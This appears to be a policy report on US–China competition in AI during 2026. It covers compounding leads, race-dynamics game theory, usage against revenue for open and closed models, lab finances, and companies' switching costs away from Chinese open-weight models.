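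OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as its researchers made more use of its coding agent, Codex. It says its computing power also grew a great deal over the same period. It expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and agents make it eight times faster, the whole project goes only $1/(0.5+0.5/8) \approx 1.8$ times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only twice as fast. This may explain how AI could write most of Google's code without a visible jump in the company's progress.

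There is less outside evidence. In August, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, unlike in the search for software vulnerabilities and new mathematics. METR called this somewhat puzzling, because in January researchers had used a simple AI model to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that laboratories keep their improvements secret, so the public record misses them.

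CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts looking at the same facts disagreed about where they lead. Some expected fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The effect on a national lead also depends on how much rivals' research speeds up. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have coding agents, and so do their Chinese competitors. If everyone's research speeds up equally, $\lambda_x$ is no higher than before.

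### What Mythos Preview gained by being first

Claude Mythos Preview is a small real-world test of what a country gains when one of its companies reaches a new ability first. From April 2026, Anthropic's selected partners could use it to search their own code for flaws, while criminals and foreign agencies couldn't simply buy access.

Anthropic's advantage with Mythos Preview was brief. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month, so Anthropic had no real monopoly even within the United States. About four months later, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's own test.

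Four months may still have helped defenders a great deal, because a flaw they repair stays repaired after the rival catches up. As an invented example, suppose partners each week fix a tenth of the remaining flaws that such a model can find. They would fix 83% of the flaws in four months (17 weeks), but only about 60% in two months. Users also have to install the fixes, and many take longer than that. An attacker's gain is less durable, since a flaw that a spy agency has saved for later is useless once somebody repairs it.

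The case supports Anthropic's claim that first access matters, but not the claim that the advantage compounds. Having Mythos Preview first did not let Anthropic or the American government stop Zhipu from matching it on that test. The government was not necessarily the main beneficiary, either, because Anthropic chose the partners. But the owner of a future model capable of disabling a rival's data centres could use its head start to prevent the rival from catching up.

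### A rival may not wait

A rival that feared such a model would have a strong reason to act before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this balance, each state holds back from trying to monopolise superintelligence because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.

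If rivals would sabotage a project that threatened to give one state a decisive advantage, concentrating chips and researchers for that purpose is self-defeating, because it gives them a clearer target. But this kind of deterrence is harder than nuclear deterrence. Rivals can detect a missile launch, but they might not notice a breakthrough in training. A state might also doubt that damaging a few data centres would stop a project whose model weights can be stored on a rack of disks.

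In Sytsma's results, measures against a compounding lead work best while the gap is small, and even strong denial that began early prevented a 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of the cases with recursive self-improvement. This makes the problem worse, because a government that believed these results would want to strike before it was sure that a threat existed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr therefore proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This is safer if both sides believe the assurances, but they would need some way to check them.

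### When racing stops being the best choice

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a game to work out when two countries would want to hold back. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. The country that gets AGI first receives $A$, and the other receives $B$. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to $x$, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added risk of disaster, such as misuse or loss of control.

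Suppose the rival is cautious. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to $1-x$, which is worth $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, and pays $c$. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will pay $c$ anyway, so it might as well race too. Racing is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does as long as

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

With the invented values $A=100$, $B=40$, $x=0.3$ and $c=10$, the left side is 12 and both countries race. The table gives the first country's average payoff.

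| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 70 | 48 |
| **Accelerate** | 72 | 60 |

Both end up with 60, though they would have had 70 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title. If the cost of a disaster rises to 15, a country that accelerates alone gets only 67, so it has no reason to break an agreement to be cautious. But racing is also stable if both are doing it, because neither wants to be the only cautious one. Each country then needs to trust the other to hold back, and agreements and inspections can help with that.

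Whether a lead would last matters even before anyone has AGI, because the gain from racing in the formula depends on $A-B$. This difference is large if the winner keeps its advantage and small if the loser catches up within months. If $B$ were 80 instead of 40, the gain from racing would drop from 12 to 4, and caution would be stable even at the lower cost. A government that wrongly expects a permanent lead may therefore start a race in which it has little to gain.

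Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, because countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Let $p$ be the chance that a round ends without AGI, $C$ a country's return in such a round if both are cautious, and $F$ its return if it alone accelerates. If both countries stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\Big] < C-F$$

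In the first example, the term in brackets is 2. If AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving each round, the left side is 0.5, so a small advantage from steady development is enough to outweigh the temptation to sprint. Steady development could have that advantage if sprinting takes chips away from paying customers, so a country with a large commercial platform would have more to lose by racing. When AGI seems close, ordinary returns count for less and the temptation to sprint is stronger.

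The game greatly simplifies reality by assuming that the two countries are identical, that exactly one of them develops AGI, and that governments, not competing companies, control the pace. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that governments might judge the same risks differently. If Beijing thought $c$ was 15 and Washington thought it was 5, Washington would still race, and Beijing would follow.

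### Preparing to ride out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should worry less about who gets AGI first. It draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers built forces that could survive an attack, which reduced the reward for striking first. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

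In the RAND game, this raises $B$, because coming second is less dangerous for a country that can defend itself. That shrinks $A-B$ and weakens the incentive to race. But resilience might also lower $c$, the cost of a disaster, which would make racing more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on what the money buys. Air defences against AI-guided drones mostly raise $B$, while stronger hospitals and power grids also lower $c$ by making a disaster easier to survive.

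Rideout would fail if a leader could gain a century of military technology in a few years, as Aschenbrenner predicted, because no amount of preparation would let the follower withstand that lead. It is a better strategy if leads fade or compound over a decade or more, as they do in most of Sytsma's runs, because the follower then has time to adapt.

### How to recognise a compounding lead

A lead can start to compound while the lag in months stays the same. With RAND's eight-month halving time, a follower six months behind needs about 1.7 times the compute that the leader would now need to reach the same performance. If AI research sped up and the halving time fell to four months, a follower with the same six-month lag would need 2.8 times the compute.

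The most direct sign of compounding would be that the compute American laboratories need to reach a fixed level of performance halves faster and faster, while Chinese developers fail to keep up. Laboratories could measure their own rate of improvement by rerunning a fixed set of experiments with the same compute every few months. So far, Google's internal index has been steady, which is evidence against compounding.

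If recursive self-improvement is working for the leader alone, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen over several generations, by more each time. One wide gap after a large training run would prove little, because the follower may close it with its next model. Outsiders would have to rely on unpublished tests to measure the gap.

For a lead to become lasting power by the economic route, American AI companies would have to reinvest a growing share of their income, and total spending on AI infrastructure would have to reach several percent of national output and stay there. The companies' models would also have to improve because more people used them, not only because the companies bought more chips.

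## Who uses which models and who earns the money

In late 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled most of the requests counted by the best-known public measure of AI use, while American closed models earned nearly all of the revenue. Supporters of the platform strategy cite the traffic, and supporters of a closed frontier cite the revenue. Both sets of figures are accurate for what they cover, but each leaves out a large part of the market.

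### Downloads and copies

Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between February 2025 and February 2026, while American ones made up 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute memo. The site also hosted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as were derived from Meta's models.

Download counts are a poor guide to use. A testing system that fetches a model fifty times a day adds fifty downloads, while a bank that fetches it once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one. Derivative models are better evidence of developer choice because making one takes some work, but some are only compressed copies and many may have no users. Neither count includes closed models.

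### Traffic on OpenRouter

Most claims that Chinese models have overtaken American ones rest on traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analyses twelve months of OpenRouter data. Traffic grew from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later, and Chinese models overtook American ones around 19 March 2026 and stayed ahead. JDN calculated that free Chinese models carried only about 10% of the traffic, so free offers don't explain the change.

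American users made a similar choice. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the November study by two House committees cited in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). In early July, an estimated 63% of American companies' tokens went to Chinese models, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

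The weekly totals that newspapers quote exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week to 22 November, but counts only the nine most-used models. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so about 80 trillion went to other models, whose nationality the totals don't show. Even if all of those models had been American, Chinese models would still have led by 111 trillion to 99 trillion.

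A bigger problem is that router customers may not represent the whole market. The venture investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, but he points out that its customers can compare prices daily and switch quickly. A company that has settled on one supplier has little reason to use a router. Suppose 1,000 firms use equal amounts of AI, and 900 of them buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The other 100 use a router, where 60 pick Chinese models. The router would show a Chinese share of 60%, but the true share would be 6%.

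Nobody knows the real proportions, but there are signs that OpenRouter's figures are heavily biased. OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, and JDN takes this as a sign that customers mostly use OpenAI's own API. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and OpenRouter's figures include none of those sales. Programming also accounts for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, so its figures are a better guide to which models programmers choose than to which ones hospitals or banks choose.

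Use on private servers creates an error in the other direction, because requests never leave the company's own machines and outsiders have no invoices or logs to count. The House study therefore warned that router data could "drastically understate" American use of Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security adds that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. To find out how three American companies used Chinese models, investigators had to ask them for documents and briefings. In the invented example, another 100 firms running Qwen on their own servers would raise the true Chinese share to about 15%, but router data would still show 60%.

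### What the traffic is worth

Token counts also don't reflect price. Premium developers' tokens can cost 10 to 30 times more than other developers' tokens, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). American developers do much better on the same platform when usage is measured in dollars. Anthropic's models drew more spending than Google's throughout 2026 until 30 November, when Google moved ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

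By a rough calculation, the Chinese traffic involves little money. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens in July, AI Central reports. At that price, the 111 trillion Chinese tokens of the November week would have cost about $16 million, or $0.8 billion over a year. That is 1% of Anthropic's annualized sales in October, which Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, estimates at $80 billion. The true figure for the Chinese traffic is higher, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models in August. But even five times as much would be only $4 billion a year.

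Figures on business spending also depend on where they are collected. In January OpenAI received about 20% of what businesses on OpenRouter spent on OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to a Wall Street Journal chart described in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Two months later Ramp, which manages companies' spending, found that OpenAI had 35% of its clients' AI spending and Anthropic 30.6%, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026). That gives OpenAI 53% of the two companies' total. Some of the difference may be a real change between January and March, but Ramp's clients also seem to favour OpenAI more than OpenRouter's do. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share rose to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Closed developers evidently lose business to each other quickly when a better model comes out.

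Consumer apps barely appear in any of these figures. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the same month, according to Sacra. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so it earns much less than the size of its audience, the largest in AI, suggests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic report annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year. They multiply four weeks of sales by 13, and Anthropic adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. This figure is higher than actual yearly revenue when sales are growing. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its annualised figure had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

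OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the company blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 for most of the slowdown.

The $80 billion and the $50 billion are not directly comparable. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that if a customer buys $1 worth of tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only the 20 cents it receives, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Because of that difference, Albergotti concluded in April that OpenAI was probably still ahead.

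Anthropic now leads OpenAI in revenue whether or not the partners' share is included. In the first half of the year, the fees Anthropic paid to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion, about a third of what it sold through cloud companies. Subtracting fees at that rate would reduce its $80 billion to about $67 billion, which is about $17 billion more than OpenAI's $50 billion. When OpenAI included everything customers paid its partners, its September figure was about $70 billion, about $10 billion less than Anthropic's unadjusted figure a month later.

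### The price gap

Estimates of how much cheaper Chinese models are range from 60% to 97%, mostly because they compare different things. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* quotes an OpenRouter employee who estimates the saving at 60% to 90%. The House study found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost one thirty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5, but that compares a small, fast model with a flagship.

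The most useful estimate of the saving from open models is 70% to 90%, from two 2025 studies that compared open and closed models of equal ability. The saving on a finished job can be much smaller because some open models use far more tokens, as Kimi K3 did in Taboga's comparison. A company that runs an open model on private servers pays nothing for the weights, but it has to buy or rent chips and pay for electricity and engineers.

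### What Chinese developers earn

The clearest accounts come from Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first half of the year, Zhipu's revenue rose 400% to 954 million yuan, or about $142 million (The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026)). MiniMax's rose 283% to $117 million (The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*). Their combined revenue was about a sixtieth of Anthropic's in the same six months.

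Zhipu and MiniMax also lose far more relative to revenue than Anthropic does. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) gives adjusted net losses of 1.96 billion yuan for Zhipu and $293 million for MiniMax, more than twice each company's revenue. Anthropic's operating loss over the same period was about 4% of its revenue. Adjusted net loss and operating loss are different measures, but the gap is too large for accounting differences to explain.

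Zhipu, an open-weight developer, reported earning 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, it earned 86.5% by running the models itself and charging for tokens. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from 50% to 26.4%, while MiniMax's was 17.9%, according to 虎嗅's *MiniMax与智谱上半年财报对比* (2026). Li Di, the founder of the AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that this takes the developers back to the economics of cloud computing. Serving one more user of a phone app costs almost nothing, but every token uses chips and electricity.

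One encouraging sign for Zhipu is that the gross margin on its token business rose from −0.4% to 24.6% in a year, according to 吕 (2026), *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. But its total revenue was about 30% below analysts' forecasts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期* (2026). The two companies may not be typical of China, because DeepSeek has far more OpenRouter traffic than both.

The Chinese state helps to cover the losses. The House committee says leading developers rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which lets them charge prices American developers struggle to match. This support is a commercial advantage even without instructions attached, because a company that doesn't have to break even can outlast its competitors. Private investors have also put in large sums. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July,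 enough to cover three and a half years of losses at its current rate.

American companies also receive much of the money that Americans spend on Chinese models. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks host these models. The developers get little from these sales unless their licences require hosts to negotiate terms, as Kimi K3's licence does for large hosts.

### Who pays for the next generation of compute

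Anthropic's revenue already covers its current computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, for both training and serving customers. Over nine months, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. The company still reported a net loss of $104 billion for that period, but most of it was an accounting charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Anthropic had borrowed money through loans that investors can swap for shares, and accounting rules record a loss when those shares rise in value.

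The next generation of compute costs much more. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, of which it expects to pay $447.5 billion before 2031. About $70 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and the rest averages roughly $116 billion a year over the following three and a quarter years. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times its October rate.

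Its customers have promised much less than that. Anthropic's contracted revenue that it had yet to earn was $13.8 billion, about two months of sales. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's largest clients have no long-term contract. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and it then raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. This would cover the first year's payments three times over, but not all the payments due by 2031.

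OpenAI depends on investors even more. It has agreed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. That is some $180 billion a year, more than three and a half times its annualised revenue. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, but investors have become more cautious. It recently sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

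Anthropic's revenue from closed models currently pays for its compute, and investors in both companies are funding future compute. They will keep investing only if they expect customers to continue paying a premium for the best models.

### Are cheap open models reducing that premium?

Some customers have already left or cut back. Coinbase halved its AI spending by running 1,200 agents on Chinese models, according to AI Central. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped their employees' AI use or moved them to cheaper models. OpenAI and Anthropic have cut some prices. Anthropic estimated that its cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

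Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% that quarter, and customers who had been with it for a year were spending about nine times as much as before. Chinese models were taking over OpenRouter at the same time, so much of the cheap traffic is probably work that nobody would have paid Claude's prices to do. Growth slowed from 144% the quarter before, but a company can't keep more than doubling its revenue every three months, whatever its competitors charge.

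The price cuts alone are weak evidence about the effect of open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other. In December 2025, Tunguz (2025) found that closed developers had kept their pricing power although open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. Open models then had 22% to 25% of OpenRouter's tokens, about a third of their later share, so that finding needs testing again. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of a given level of ability to keep falling, while models that can do new kinds of work still command a premium. Anthropic's prices fit this pattern. In autumn 2026, Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5.5, for routine work, cost $10.

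Revenue alone might not show that a developer's premium is shrinking. If the developer halves its price to keep a customer, it has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and it needs more chips to produce them. Its revenue could therefore hold steady while the profit meant to pay for the next model disappears.

### How bond markets reacted to open and closed releases

Investors in government bonds seem to react differently to the two kinds of model. Economists predict that long-term interest rates will rise if people come to expect either great abundance or extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in an earlier study that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed.

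*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight releases, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025. It tracked bond yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after. A regression estimated the effects of open and closed releases separately, removed the general trend in yields, and summed the effects where the periods overlapped.

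Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. The difference was statistically significant ($p<0.01$), though the rise around open releases was less certain on its own. Across all 47 releases combined, the effect was close to zero. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and Chinese open models had much the same effect as other open models.

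Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Large technology companies can pay for closed AI with their own cash. Open models let many more firms invest, and those firms may borrow to do it. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater risk.

The result is fragile. Each release has a window of 31 business days, so the 47 windows total about 1,450 days, roughly twice the length of the whole period. A typical day falls inside two windows, and the result depends on the assumption that overlapping effects add up. Other economic news may also have coincided with the releases. Shares in American AI companies seemed to do worse around open releases, which would fit the idea that open models reduce their profits, but those estimates were too noisy to rely on. The study gives some reason to think that a country's choice between open and closed models affects its whole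 economy, but it isn't enough for a government to choose between them.

### Who is ahead

| Measure | Leader in late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People using an app | OpenAI's ChatGPT (closed) | Fairly high, since Gemini's billion users are monthly, not weekly |
| Developers who pick a model for each task | DeepSeek (open-weight) | High for OpenRouter's customers, low for everyone else |
| Developers who adapt a model | Alibaba's Qwen (open-weight) | Fairly high, though many derivatives may have no users |
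| Revenue from models | Anthropic (closed) | High, on either accounting method |
| Use on private servers | Probably Chinese open-weight models | Low, because nobody can count it |

By David Sacks's test of market share, the United States leads in revenue but trails among developers who compare competing models. American cloud companies benefit whichever country's models developers choose. Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing. All three also collect fees for reselling Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese models as well. The American stack therefore earns more than the spread of Chinese models suggests, but its model layer is the most exposed to low-priced competitors.

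### Figures that would show commercial failure

The clearest sign of trouble for closed models would be revenue falling at both OpenAI and Anthropic while token use keeps growing. If revenue falls at only one, the other has probably taken its customers. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. The company blamed the decline on expensive short-term capacity. If the ratio kept falling towards 1 after that capacity expired, customers would no longer be contributing much to the next generation of models. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, and it would have to more than double its November revenue rate to reach that.

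Open-weight developers would be failing if they could not raise prices without losing customers. Zhipu's gross margin on tokens is the key measure, because a return to zero would mean that competition had taken away its only large source of income. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected Zhipu to reach 5 billion yuan in revenue in 2026, which would require more than four times as much revenue in the second half as in the first, and to make an adjusted profit by 2028. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, it would also suggest that giving them away was not profitable.

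China's strategy could survive commercial failure if Beijing thought foreign dependence on Chinese models was worth the cost of continuing to cover the developers' losses. Private investors have no such reason to support an American laboratory that can no longer charge a premium, though Washington could take their place.

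## Whether adoption creates lasting dependence

A platform gives a country lasting power only if customers stay when something better or cheaper comes along. In the Strong and Cheap example, customers who switched early lost tools worth $40 a month, which slowed the move to the cheaper service. If customers actually lose almost nothing by switching, a country could supply most of the world's models one year and few of them the next. How much customers lose by leaving differs greatly between chips, cloud services, models and applications.

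### The cost of leaving each layer

Chips are probably the hardest layer to leave. Programmers usually work with Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which includes fast, thoroughly tested routines for the arithmetic that neural networks need. A developer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite or retune this software for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, and then work out why training runs that used to be stable now crash. DeepSeek is moving its libraries from CUDA to CANN, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

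Other Chinese developers have had reason to do the same since October 2022, when Washington first restricted AI chips. Yet four years later Moonshot still preferred to rent computing power abroad for training, and was only planning to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Software is only part of the reason. A person familiar with the company said the computing capacity available in China could not make up for losing Moonshot's overseas supply. Still, this is the clearest case of customers staying with a supplier whose government was trying to cut them off.

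The main expense of leaving a cloud provider is labour. A company that rents servers usually keeps its data there too, uses the provider's databases and sets its employees' permissions in the provider's format. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per gigabyte, copying 500 terabytes elsewhere would cost $25,000, but rewriting the programs that depend on those databases could occupy a team for a year. The July open letter promoted by Microsoft and Nvidia argued that open weights assure customers they won't get stuck with a single provider. Open weights do let customers leave the model's developer, but a hospital that runs Qwen through one cloud company's tools may still find that company hard to leave, which benefits signatories that rent out servers.

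Models are easier to replace. Many hosts accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a name and an address. It takes more work to rewrite the instructions given to the model, repeat any fine-tuning, and check that the new model doesn't make new mistakes. A company that has kept its training examples can reuse them for the tuning, so it doesn't have to collect the data again.

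People also get attached to applications because they keep their files there and know the menus. But the owner of an application can usually change the model underneath without users noticing, so a programmer's loyalty to Cursor does not make them dependent on Moonshot. A country that supplies only the model therefore gains little from how hard the application is to leave.

### What three American companies told Congress

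The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, before publishing their report on Chinese models on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The article found no allegation in roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages that any of the companies had broken the law.

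Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg in an interview carried by ArcaMax that the company sends those developers no data and also uses American open models. In 2025 Airbnb was using 13 models at once, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

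Press accounts of the report give no estimate of how long Airbnb would need to switch from Qwen. The summaries should be fairly easy to move to another model, because staff can run it on old cases and compare the results. The assistant would need more testing, since its mistakes reach customers directly.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could move most of the other uses almost immediately.

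This difference affects how much a supplier can charge. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and plans two years ahead. If replacing it takes four engineers six months, at $250,000 a year each, switching costs $500,000. The supplier could charge up to 25% more than an equally good rival before switching would save the company money. If one engineer can do the work in a week, switching costs about $5,000, and the supplier could charge only about 0.25% more. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a supplier has pricing power over a few deeply embedded uses and almost none over the rest.

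DoorDash had reason to play down its dependence, because the investigators it was answering disapproved of it. But its earlier behaviour supports the estimate. Quartz (2026) reports that the company's AI research lab found both Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had relied on before. DoorDash's co-founder said it was giving lower-level work to Kimi, so it was willing to mix Chinese and American suppliers in the same system.

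Anysphere's case is different because it built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. That does not commit it to stop using them, and the accounts published so far give no date. But switching should be unusually easy for Anysphere because SpaceX, which bought the company in a $60 billion deal, is developing its own Grok models with Cursor's help, as Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* points out. SpaceX would have a commercial reason to replace Kimi even if nobody in Washington objected.

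### How far the Huawei comparison holds

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee, think the United States is repeating its mistake with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In their foreword, they recall that the House intelligence committee warned about the companies' equipment in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

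Replacing a model is physically much simpler than replacing Huawei's equipment. A telephone company had to buy new equipment, send crews to its towers and keep the network running in the meantime, while a company that drops Qwen can load another model onto the same servers. DoorDash's worst case is six months, whereas the chairmen say removing Huawei's equipment takes years.

The chairmen reply that Chinese models are harder to find than Huawei radios. The maker of a radio on a tower is easy to identify, but buyers may not know whose model is inside a product, as happened with Composer 2. The Huawei programme also had a limited number of carriers to pay, while nobody has a list of the companies that run Chinese weights.

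Most of the cost would probably come from the search, which the government could make cheaper in advance. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. The administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It is unclear whether that idea will go further. If companies kept lists of the models in their products, Congress would have much less reason to expect another $5 billion cost.

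In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. This may explain why they adopt Chinese models, but it also suggests a cheap American model could win them back.

The comparison is stronger when a Chinese company also sells the rest of the stack. Lawfare likens open weights to the subsidised equipment that helped Chinese telecoms companies enter poorer countries. The weights cost almost nothing, but running them requires chips, data centres and networks, which are far more expensive. A government that accepts a free model and then buys a Huawei data centre to run it is much closer to the dependence the chairmen fear.

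### What a developer controls after the download

A developer's power over a user depends mostly on where the model runs.

| What the developer or its government can do | Closed model, through an API | Open model, rented from another company | Open model, on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | Yes | Only if the host complies | No |
| Raise the price of the current version | Yes | Through the host's licence, if the terms allow it | Rarely, and only through the licence |
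| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape the answers | Yes, at any time | Through the original training | Through the original training |

Someone who uses Kimi through Moonshot's own app is in the first column, because the released weights don't help them until they move to another host.

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the main remaining leverage over them is access to the next version. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so a company that built on K2 could expect a much better base every six months. The Business Times reports that this interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses its overseas computing power. Zhipu has already fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5. American rules could therefore interrupt Chinese updates even if Beijing did nothing. Users would still have the old versions, but each month of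 delay would give them more reason to try a competitor's model.

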